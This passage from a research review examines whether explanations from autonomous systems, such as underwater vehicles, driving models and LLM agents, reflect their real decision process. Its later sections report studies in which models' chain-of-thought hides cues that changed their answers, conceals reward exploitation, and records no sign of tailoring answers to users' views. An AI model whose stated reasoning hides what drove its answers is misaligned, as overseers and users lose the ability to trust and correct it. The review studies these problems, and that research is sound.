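| Understanding of what they were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
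| Average of the two | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Explanations worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust in the system | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Participants rated their understanding highest when given several brief reasons, and the difference from both other forms was statistically significant. Trust, satisfaction and whether the explanations were worth reading did not differ significantly. The results of Kulesza's study had favoured several detailed reasons. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their participants already knew the details, so the longer text only took more effort to read.

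They also suggest why the single reason scored low. In one video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's two questions. People who had seen a full list could find the new reason on it, but those who had seen only one may have felt that the system had changed its mind. The paper's text places this change in the video about the upward spiral, but the printed conversation for that question gives the GPS fix both times.

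By the last video, however, the group given one detailed reason gave the highest scores for understanding how the vehicles work. They may have built up knowledge from video to video. The last video was also the only one with a "why not" question, about a target the vehicle wasn't visiting, and a detailed statement of procedure may suit such a question better. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so the two effects can't be separated.

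### How strong is the evidence?

The difference between the forms of answer is less certain than the significance tests suggest. The test statistic for the average score was 17.8. If the test had used one score for each of the 21 people, the highest possible value would be 20, and 17.8 would mean that the form of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ranked scores. The groups overlap too much for that, because their averages are less than a point apart and individual scores typically lie about a point from the average. The test must therefore have treated several answers from the same person as if they came from different people. With only seven people in each group, one or two generous raters could also produce much of the difference.

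The study also had no group without explanations. In a short review of the work in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) write that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models. The study can't really establish that. Before the videos, participants rated their own understanding of underwater vehicles at 6.2 and 6.3 out of 7, and afterwards they answered a different question, whether the explanations had helped. The scores show only that experienced people thought the explanations added something.

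A later study by the same group, *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023), found that people can be wrong about how well they understand. It collected 238 sets of responses from members of the public, who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot, chose from a list what had happened, and rated their confidence. They then read the robot's explanation, which the researchers had written by hand, and answered again. When the explanation gave the cause of a failure, such as low power, more people identified the failure correctly. When it only recounted events, for instance that the robot had set off, slowed to a stop and been unable to continue, people became more confident but no more accurate.

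Operators who know their vehicles may judge their own understanding better than these participants did, but the study of 21 specialists didn't test this. The group already had a suitable method from *Keep Me in the Loop*, in which they interrupted a simulated mission and asked 16 of the manufacturer's staff factual questions about it, so they could count correct answers. That work covered MIRIAM's reports of status and progress, not its explanations of behaviour.

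### The missing comparison with the vehicle

None of these studies shows whether the reasons MIRIAM gives are what actually caused the vehicle's behaviour. The papers on MIRIAM report no comparison between the expert's tree and Neptune's actual decisions. The participants in the 21-person study couldn't make that comparison because they saw only the chart and the chat. If the tree had given a false but plausible reason for a spiral, they would probably have rated it just as highly.

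The comparison looks feasible, because SeeByte wrote Neptune, its staff helped to write the papers, and the researchers had a simulator that ran Neptune. They could have recorded which condition in the software started each ascent, asked MIRIAM for a reason each time, and counted how often the reason matched the recorded condition. Counting separately for each confidence label would also have shown whether "high" was justified.

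The papers on MIRIAM also report no trial of the speak-aloud method on a learned model. The group used other methods to explain a learned model in *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments* (Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They trained neural networks on five demonstrations by a person driving a robot around an inspection site. The networks predict the robot's path for the next five seconds. To explain a path, the system finds which nearby objects affect the prediction and works out what would have to change for the robot to take a different path. It then fills in templates to produce explanations such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel".

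No expert narrated the robot's behaviour. The researchers note that earlier robots often had well-defined behaviour that an expert could describe, but adaptive robots may behave in ways "too complicated even for experts to understand". This view is much more cautious than the 2018 claim that the speak-aloud method could also be used for complex deep learning models.

Experts have continued to write explanations in the group's work. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024), 21 people from the robotics industry and universities chose between explanations from experts' templates and explanations from a language model. They preferred templates in 70% of their answers and the language model in 15%, and most of the rest favoured both equally. Each question offered two templates and one explanation from the language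 model, so random choices would favour templates by two to one, but the actual ratio was nearly five to one. The researchers still see a need for language models, because templates take a long time to write and work poorly in complex or changing situations. The preference for templates is also not evidence about where the reasons in a template should come from.

The group has turned to recorded data for the reasons themselves. Gavriilidis's thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* (2025) combines expert knowledge with surrogates. An earlier paper by Gavriilidis and colleagues, on a surrogate of marine vehicles, comes closest to testing an expert's account. They first interviewed a SeeByte expert in depth and drew a decision tree of when a vehicle switches from one behaviour to another. They used this tree to decide which data to collect, and settled on five features, including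 the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. They then trained several kinds of model on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions.

The researchers chose a decision tree as the surrogate. Its accuracy was about 90%, and a neural network, though more flexible, did no better, so the features were probably what limited accuracy. The researchers suspect that the features left out some internal state of the software. In their example of a false explanation, the value of one feature caused the surrogate to miss that a survey had already started.

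If the expert's account uses only those five features, it leaves out something that the vehicle's behaviour depends on, and rearranging the tree would not make it right in every case. The expert's tree could hardly have scored much above 90% on the same records, and may have scored far lower. Gavriilidis and colleagues had both the tree and the records but published no accuracy figure for the tree.

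## Can a program learn to explain from people who narrate their own play or driving?

For MIRIAM, researchers arranged one expert's reasons in a tree by hand. A neural network can replace this manual work if it is trained on enough examples of people explaining their own actions. It produces a rationale, which justifies an action in the terms a person would use but is not meant to show how the system chose it.

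Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, tried this with *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. Their method has five steps:

1. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for 10 seconds after every move. The microphone came on and the player explained the move aloud.
2. Software transcribed the explanation. Players could correct the text at once, and again at the end while watching a replay. This produced over 2,000 moves with explanations.
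3. The researchers wrote each game state as a string of symbols for the contents of the squares, and added the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.
4. They trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation, on these pairs of strings and explanations. One half of the network encodes the string as numbers, and the other half turns the numbers into a sentence, word by word.
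5. To explain a new move, they give the network the state and the move, and it produces a sentence.

The method works for any agent whose states and actions can be written as strings, but the network receives no other information about the agent. The researchers' *Frogger* agent learned a table of the expected future reward of each move, and the network receives none of those numbers. If an agent that moved at random jumped left in the same state as the trained agent, the network would give the same reason for both jumps.

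An earlier version, described in *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), had only 225 explained moves from 12 players. The researchers used them to write a grammar that generates suitable sentences for each situation, so every test case had a known right answer. The network chose the right grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common rule was right in about 17% to 20%. An answer counted as right if it matched what the grammar would produce for that situation, regardless of why the agent made the move.

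### Reasons from outside the window

In the 2019 work, 128 people watched five videos of *Frogger* moves. Each video came with three rationales: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and one that three researchers agreed was the best human explanation of that move. They rated each rationale on four statements, including "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." The network's rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four, and the best human ones scored higher still.

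Human players, not an artificial agent, made the moves in these videos. Ehsan and colleagues fed those moves into the network and presented its output as an agent's explanations. The study is good evidence that the network can give sensible reasons for a person's moves, but it can't show whether the reasons fit an artificial agent's decisions.

Another 65 people compared two versions of the network on the same moves. The *focused-view* version receives only the 7×7 grid of squares around the frog, and the *complete-view* version receives the whole board. For one step to the left, the focused-view rationale was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". The complete-view rationale was that the logs further up didn't look like they would arrive in time.

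| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

The researchers chose the 7×7 window because their learning agent needs no more than that to play well. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) write in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that the focused view reflects what the agent is considering, while the complete view can draw on information that the algorithm "is not considering". The window extends three squares from the frog in each direction, so a rationale about a log five squares away gives a reason this agent could not have had. Yet people preferred the complete-view version, which can produce such rationales, by about three to one. Focused-view rationales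 can also be false, but not because they cite something outside the window.

Participants had no way to notice the problem. One wanted complete-view rationales after a mistake because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning", but in the learning agent that reasoning might never have taken place.

*Frogger* players talk about what they want and expect, and people seem to like explanations that do this. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people often explain a self-driving car as if it had goals and beliefs. People found an explanation more satisfying the more purposeful it seemed, whether they thought the driver was a person or a machine. This kind of satisfaction reflects plausibility, and a network trained on human speech is well placed to produce plausible explanations.

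### The case for rationales

Ehsan and colleagues never claimed that their rationales expose an agent's real process. They argue that people communicate well by giving plausible motives, even when they have no conscious access to what drove their behaviour. Rationales are also easy for non-experts to understand and quick enough to produce while a person and a robot work together. Anyone who needs a deeper account can add another kind of explanation.

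This defence is fair for a talking game character but much weaker for a robot that has just failed. The researchers suggest that a companion robot could give short focused-view rationales in everyday situations and switch to the complete view to report failures and unexpected behaviour. In those cases, somebody is likely to repair the robot based on its explanation.

The comparison with people is also imperfect because people, however unreliable about their own motives, are at least explaining their own actions. In *Frogger*, sixty people supplied the reasons and a different agent would supply the action. But a researcher who has the agent can easily check a rationale. If it mentions a truck, the researcher can remove the truck from the board and see whether the agent still makes the same move.

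### A driving instructor thinks aloud

Some driving instructors practise commentary driving, in which the driver says aloud what he sees and what he plans to do about it. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded an advanced instructor doing this in London in a car fitted with sensors. In three hours of video, he usually announced an observation and then his plan, and made general remarks once the car was moving steadily. He also mentioned alternatives, such as going round a bus, which he said would have left him stuck behind another vehicle.

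The commentary mainly determined the style of the explanations. For the content, annotators labelled the road users in each video frame and marked those that influenced the car. The researchers reduced each frame to five inputs: the most important road user in each of three lanes, the traffic light, and the car's next action. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, to predict whether the car would stop, move on, or change lane to the left or right. To explain a prediction, the software follows a path through one of the trees, keeps the tests with the highest Shapley values, and uses them to fill in a template. One explanation was "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" is the car.

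The forest predicted 75% of the test cases correctly, while always answering "move" would have been right about a third of the time. But each case is a single frame, and the researchers sampled the training and test frames at random. Frames from the same manoeuvre could therefore be in both sets, which would make the task easier.

The instructor was driving, so the forest is a surrogate for him, although the paper describes the explanations as those of an autonomous vehicle. In one of the paper's examples, the car changes lane to the right, but the forest predicts that it will go straight, and the explanation gives the green light as the reason for going straight. Zhang and colleagues' system would have withheld this explanation because the forest's prediction doesn't match the car's action.

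In another example, the explanation says that the car moves to the left lane because its next goal is to move to the right lane. The researchers explain that the lane led into roadside buildings, and that they had left static objects out of the inputs. As with the traffic lights in the policy graph, the reason given was false because the vocabulary was too limited.

Twenty licensed drivers rated the explanations for 12 short clips. An average of 14 of the 20 rated the explanation fully correct for stops, but only two or three did for lane changes to the right. As with MIRIAM's answers, these ratings don't show whether an explanation gave the instructor's real reason.

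### Introspection and rationalisation

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, distinguish *introspective explanations*, which are based on the system's internal state, from *rationalisations*, which justify its behaviour after the fact. They produced both kinds for a neural network that predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard video. The network weights the regions of each image, and a region with no weight can't affect its output, so an introspective explanation should refer to regions with high weights.

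The study compared three methods of choosing the regions an explanation draws on. For each method, three people judged explanations of 250 video clips, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

| Regions used for the explanation | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|
| The driving network's own regions | 62.4% |
| Separately learned regions, with a penalty for differing from the driving network's | 66.0% |
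| Separately learned regions, with no penalty (rationalisation) | 64.0% |

The explanations tied most closely to the driving network came last, but the gaps were only four or five clips each, too small to establish an order. The judges also had no way to test whether an explanation gave the network's actual reason for acting. If the network slowed down because of a shadow while the car in front happened to be braking, a judge would reject the true explanation and accept the false one.

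The training data also favour the false explanation. Kim and colleagues paid online workers to watch 77 hours of driving, imagine that they were driving instructors, and write down what the driver was doing and why. The researchers acknowledge that these reasons are rationalisations, because the workers were observers, and that nobody can obtain a human account of what the driving network "was thinking". So even their introspective explanations use the network's internal state to choose among reasons that onlookers gave for human drivers.

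Live commentary has the advantage of coming from the driver during the drive. Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023), in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, trained a similar model on 9.5 hours of London driving, with explanations that drew on the driver's commentary. They argue that such data give insight into the driver's real decisions. On a measure of how closely generated explanations match the reference sentences, the model scored 68% with the London data and 10% with the online workers' explanations. But the researchers note that the London sentences are much easier to match, because they use only 34 different words and follow a standard pattern. Even if an explanation is true of the London driver, it may not be true of a network that later drives the same streets.

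### From commentator to driver

Wayve, a British self-driving company, began with a separate commentator, LINGO-1. *Wayve pioneers new AI model for autonomous driving* (White, 2023) describes it as a model that commented on driving scenes and answered questions about what mattered in them. It was "open-loop", meaning that it didn't control the car, much as the *Frogger* network didn't control the frog. Wayve trained it on commentary that its expert drivers gave as they drove, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*.

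Its successor, LINGO-2, both speaks and drives. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a language model receives encoded camera images, together with the car's speed and route, and produces a path and a commentary. In the announcement, Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, Wayve presents LINGO-2 as the first model of this type on public roads and says it uses language to help "explain and determine driving behavior".

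Combining language and driving in one model allows the words to affect the driving but doesn't ensure that they do. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some derive the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a driving model's answers could be inconsistent with its behaviour unless training ties its language to its actions.

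Here too, the reasons in the training data are often rationalisations, this time written by other models. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4.1 a description of each scene and the path a human driver then took, and asked it to explain the path. People reviewed about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back only two. They could check whether an explanation was logical, but not whether it gave the driver's actual reasons. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses a similar procedure because the same movement can have different causes, and the recorded path alone doesn't show which one applied.

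### Does the stated reason affect the path?

Song and colleagues trained driving models on about 50,000 such examples, leaving out different parts of the data. The models planned almost as well without the reasoning, but much worse without the car's motion and route. A model given only the text about motion and route, with no images or reasoning, matched or beat the model given everything. Further training that rewarded accurate plans and a reasoning format made little difference. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product and that the models plan mainly from the car's motion and route.

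That experiment compares separately trained models, however. A model trained without reasoning may learn another way to plan, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model that writes out its reasons uses them. Testing that requires changing the reasons inside one model and seeing whether the path changes.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version with the same images. Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. The effect of an edit is

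D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is the average distance between two paths. To put the models on a common scale, the table gives this effect as a percentage of the change that results from blanking out the cameras. The figures for ORION come from a different set of scenes.

| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
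| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Rewrite the decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters much less. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, and even there the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of losing the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because a car without cameras is almost blind. A good planner should also resist some of these edits. If the text is changed to "speed up" and the images show a pedestrian ahead, you'd want the planner to follow the images. In that case the text alone doesn't determine the path, so it can't be the complete reason for it.

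Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each unedited path went in the direction its text described. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 this happened in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. The test may be too harsh on Alpamayo-1.5, because its text often describes small nudges, and on a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up further right than it started. Even so, the direction in the text made a median difference of one centimetre to where Alpamayo-1.5's path ended, compared with seven metres for AutoVLA.

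AutoVLA therefore drives as its text describes, but mostly not because the text determines the path. The two probably agree because AutoVLA derives both from the same images and driving instructions. An observer who only compared the text with the driving would rate AutoVLA as highly faithful and overestimate how much the path depends on the text.

In another test, the researchers erased an object cited as the reason in the model's reasoning and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object, so the text does depend on the scene, but the planned path didn't always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning first gave a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. With the truck erased, the reasoning gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason to nudge left, but the planned path was almost the same.

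According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the path planner in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models has access to the images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as the written reasoning, so information can bypass the reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training stages meant to strengthen the reasoning and align the model's output, but this training leaves the other routes open.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found an even weaker connection in Alpamayo-1.5. When they replaced its reasoning with texts that recommended incompatible manoeuvres, the path never changed. They tried this in only one scene, though, so the average effects that Manalu and colleagues measured over hundreds of scenes are better evidence. Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if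 the light had been red. Models that answered better did not plan noticeably better paths (r = −0.1 between correct answers and path error), so a model can evidently learn either skill without the other.

Training a model to drive better doesn't reliably improve the reasons it gives. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a planner to keep its description of the scene, its justification, its decision and its path consistent with one another. It scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than a model trained to match its actions to its reasoning, and 18% higher than one trained only to reduce path errors. It also responded 1.6 times as strongly to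 rare situations edited into the images.

They treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a planner can write a perfectly consistent explanation and still compute the path some other way. Their stricter definition requires that replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text produce a right turn. They consider that test impractical as a training objective, but Manalu and colleagues have shown that it is practical for checking a finished model, provided that the investigator can edit the model's text before it plans.

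## Can agents built on language models be explained from their logs or their own words?

An agent built on a language model works through a task in steps. At each step it may call a tool, such as a web search or a calculator, and use the result to choose its next action. The software that runs the agent keeps a log, called an execution trace, of the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, any error messages and the final answer. The trace often also includes reasoning the agent wrote along the way, so an investigator can study both the agent's actions and its stated reasons, as with the driving models.

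Traces suit model-agnostic methods because agents with different designs all produce them. One agent may alternate between reasoning and tool calls while another writes a plan and revises it, but both send requests and receive results. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that checking a trace against a list of criteria could reliably show where an agent's run had gone wrong, while scores for input features could not. For example, inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and Happe (2026) condense many traces into a diagram of an agent's situations and the moves between them, similar to a policy graph. They used it to find the strategies of an agent that tests computer security by attacking vulnerable machines.

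### From a log to a report

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, aim to explain a single run to an ordinary user. Their method has six steps:

1. Software converts the trace into a standard sequence and marks each item as a user query, a tool input, a tool output, a reflection (the agent's written reasoning), an error or the final response.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that somebody could check separately. Some concern the content of the answer and others its form.
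3. For each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as met, judging by its next action. It also proposes what evidence the log holds for each requirement. Evidence is external if the environment returned it, for example through a tool, and internal if it comes from the agent's own text. Every proposal must point to a specific item in the log.
4. Fixed rules discard proposals that point to a missing item or to one of the wrong kind. An optional check also tests whether the cited text really implies that the requirement is met.
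5. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and give each requirement one of eight labels.
6. A language model writes the narrative from the finished report and may refer only to what the report contains.

| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
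| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The last four labels are mismatches. The language model that writes the narrative doesn't have to find them itself, unlike GPT-4, which had to pick the relevant test from a long decision path.

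### A tide table for the wrong day

Suppose an operator gives an agent a goal with two requirements, to find the time of tomorrow's low tide at a survey site and the forecast wind speed at that hour. The agent looks up a tide table, but the tool returns today's, with low tide at 14:20. The agent then requests the wind forecast for 14:20 tomorrow, gets 12 knots, and reports both figures. Low tide comes roughly 50 minutes later each day, so the time is wrong and the wind forecast is for the wrong hour.

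The agent's request for a forecast for 14:20 shows that it is treating the first requirement as met. The log contains no external evidence that it has been met, because the table is for today, and the agent has written nothing about tomorrow's tide. The label is therefore "ungrounded", and the operator can learn from the narrative that the agent used 14:20 without finding tomorrow's tide. The label would be the same even if tomorrow's low tide were at 14:20, because Vineis and colleagues do not try to judge whether the answer is correct.

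The fixed rules check less than they seem to. They can confirm that the tide table is in the log and that a tool returned it, but a language model has to judge whether a table for today is evidence about tomorrow. If it wrongly accepts the table and nothing corrects it, the label becomes "externally grounded" and the report does not show the mistake.

If the agent had first written "Low tide tomorrow is at 14:20" in its reasoning, that sentence would count as internal evidence and the label would become "self grounded", which the method doesn't count as a mismatch. The agent would have no new information about the tide, but the same mistake would now look consistent. Readers should therefore treat "self grounded" as a warning wherever the answer depends on facts about the outside world.

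### How closely the reports followed the logs

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from two sets of questions. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that need several tools, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several sources. They built two agents with the same language model and tools. The first, a ReAct agent, alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and the second plans, acts and reflects in a loop. Traces of a third agent came from TRAIL, a public collection. These traces mainly record the agent's internal reasoning and show no explicit calls to external tools.

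For 32 of the traces, a human annotator built the report from the log. The researchers then calculated the share of the annotator's entries that the method reproduced. For comparison, they had the same language model write the whole report in one go from the same steps, requirements and report format.

| Agent | Full method | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Plan, act and reflect | 0.84 | 0.06 |
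| TRAIL | 0.64 | 0.05 |

An entry counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong, including the reference to the supporting item in the log, so a direct report could describe most of a run correctly and still score close to zero. The annotators followed the method's own scheme, and the paper doesn't report how often two annotators would agree. The scores show that the six steps fill in this scheme much more reliably than a single prompt does, even on the longest traces, but not that the scheme is the best way to describe a run. TRAIL's score may be lower because its tool calls are missing, which makes it harder to separate internal from external evidence.

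Ratings of the narratives are evidence that depends less on the scheme. Human raters judged 12 of 26 narratives that a language model wrote straight from the log to be unfaithful to it, but none of the 32 from the full method. They still rated 73% of the direct narratives positively for completeness. In a third version, the same narrator worked from the directly prompted reports. Only 48% of its narratives seemed complete, against 94% for the full method. About 90% were faithful to the reports, which means they would also repeat any errors in them.

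A language model used as a judge was a poor substitute for the human raters on overall quality, approving 83% of the direct narratives while the humans approved 22%. It did better on faithfulness when it could compare each narrative with the full method's report, and it flagged 14 of the 16 narratives that humans had found unfaithful to the log.

Writing straight from the log also produced no narrative in 99 of the 548 cases, even after 20 attempts, partly because some traces exceeded the language model's input limit. The full method always produced one. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering and that the human sample was small. The explanations are meant for end users, but the study measured ratings and did not test whether the explanations helped users do anything better.

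### The same log from different causes

Vineis and colleagues also point out that their method can explain only what the log records. Suppose two agents produce the tide log above. The first agent's language model misread the date on the table. The second agent's model took 14:20 from an example in its instructions and would have used that time whatever the table contained. The explanation "The agent treated the time as known without evidence" is true of both, but an engineer would have to correct them differently.

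An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the log without identifying the computation behind it, as with the three vehicles that surfaced before every survey. If the log included the instructions, the engineer might notice the example, but would still have to change the time in it and rerun the agent to find out whether the example had an effect.

The agent's written reasoning may partly fill this gap. Language models often write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike the *Frogger* rationales, this text comes from the system that acts, and it comes before the answer. The model also takes the text as input while it continues, so the reasoning can affect the result. But the text may leave out other things that affected the result.

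Many researchers nevertheless rely on chain-of-thought text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. About 22% based methods or safety arguments on the assumption that this text reflects the model's computation. Among 37 papers on autonomous systems, 14 did so.

### Planting a cue

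Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful without looking inside the model. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Anthropic published a study of this kind in 2025, using six types of cue. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study found that when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led models to exploit cues for reward, their reasoning mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

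Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the model Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. It also depended on the cue:

| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
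|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so a single percentage can't be treated as a fixed property of a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted looser acknowledgements. Classifying the same responses in a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's from 68.3% to 98.9%.

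Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although a brief answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

Agents often receive their information from tools, and this matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models about contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received information about the user's views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. This information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

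Gema and colleagues looked for more than a mention. They counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. If F is the share of answers that follow those views, and R is the share of these whose reasoning records the decision, then the share of unrecorded tailoring is

F × (1 − R).

If half the answers follow the user's views and 40% of those record the decision, 30% of all answers are tailored without a record.

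In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same words came from a user message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 points more common with tools. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common with user messages.

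An execution trace can partly make up for omissions in the agent's reasoning, because it contains the emails that the tool returned even if the reasoning never mentions them. The trace shows that the agent received the emails, and an investigator can then remove them and rerun the agent to see whether the answer changes.

### What a missing mention shows

If a cue changes a model's answer but the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is not a full account of what the answer depended on. Showing that the cue caused the change takes some care, because the answer can differ between two runs for other reasons. A mention of the cue is weaker evidence about whether the reasoning is faithful because, as Barez and colleagues note, the reasoning can mention a cue even when the rest of it has no effect on the answer.

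Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that happens inside a large network, so it may omit the cue and still describe real steps towards the answer. To test this, they generated many responses to the same question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. With less obvious cues, extra responses made little difference for any of the three. Someone who reads only one response may therefore still not learn about the cue.

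Their second test is more informative. Let x be the question without the cue and c the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question with the cue and c′ the reasoning written for that. The researchers combined questions and reasoning in new ways and measured p, the probability of the answer that the cue suggests:

- direct effect of the cue = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- effect through the reasoning = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

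Suppose p is 10% with neither the cue nor the reasoning it produced. If adding the cue alone raises p to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If the model instead gets the question without the cue, but with the reasoning written under the cue, and p rises from 10% to 35%, the effect through the reasoning is 25 points.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor cue affected answers through the reasoning for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the cue. The reasoning was therefore more than a justification added after the decision. Their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions of the cue, but two of their other tests gave broadly the same result when limited to texts containing none of the cue's words.

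This establishes that the reasoning took part in the process, but we still can't safely rely on it to show what the decision depended on. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier because of a remark in an email, and its reasoning discusses only price and delivery. The remark may well have influenced the recommendation through that discussion, yet the buyer will believe that price and delivery decided it. Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to disclose every factor critical to the answer, so this reasoning fails their standard whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

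Cue tests may also put a model in an unusual state. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step changes the likely final answer. With a cue in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B mostly wrote steps that made no real difference, because the cue had largely settled the answer. Reasoning may matter more on a hard question without a cue, so the result of a cue test may not apply there.

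Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less but were still not entirely faithful.

### The case for stated reasons

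An incomplete explanation can still tell people a lot about how a model behaves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two features. A second language model saw the first model's diagnosis for one patient and predicted its diagnosis for the other, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure of success is

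(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

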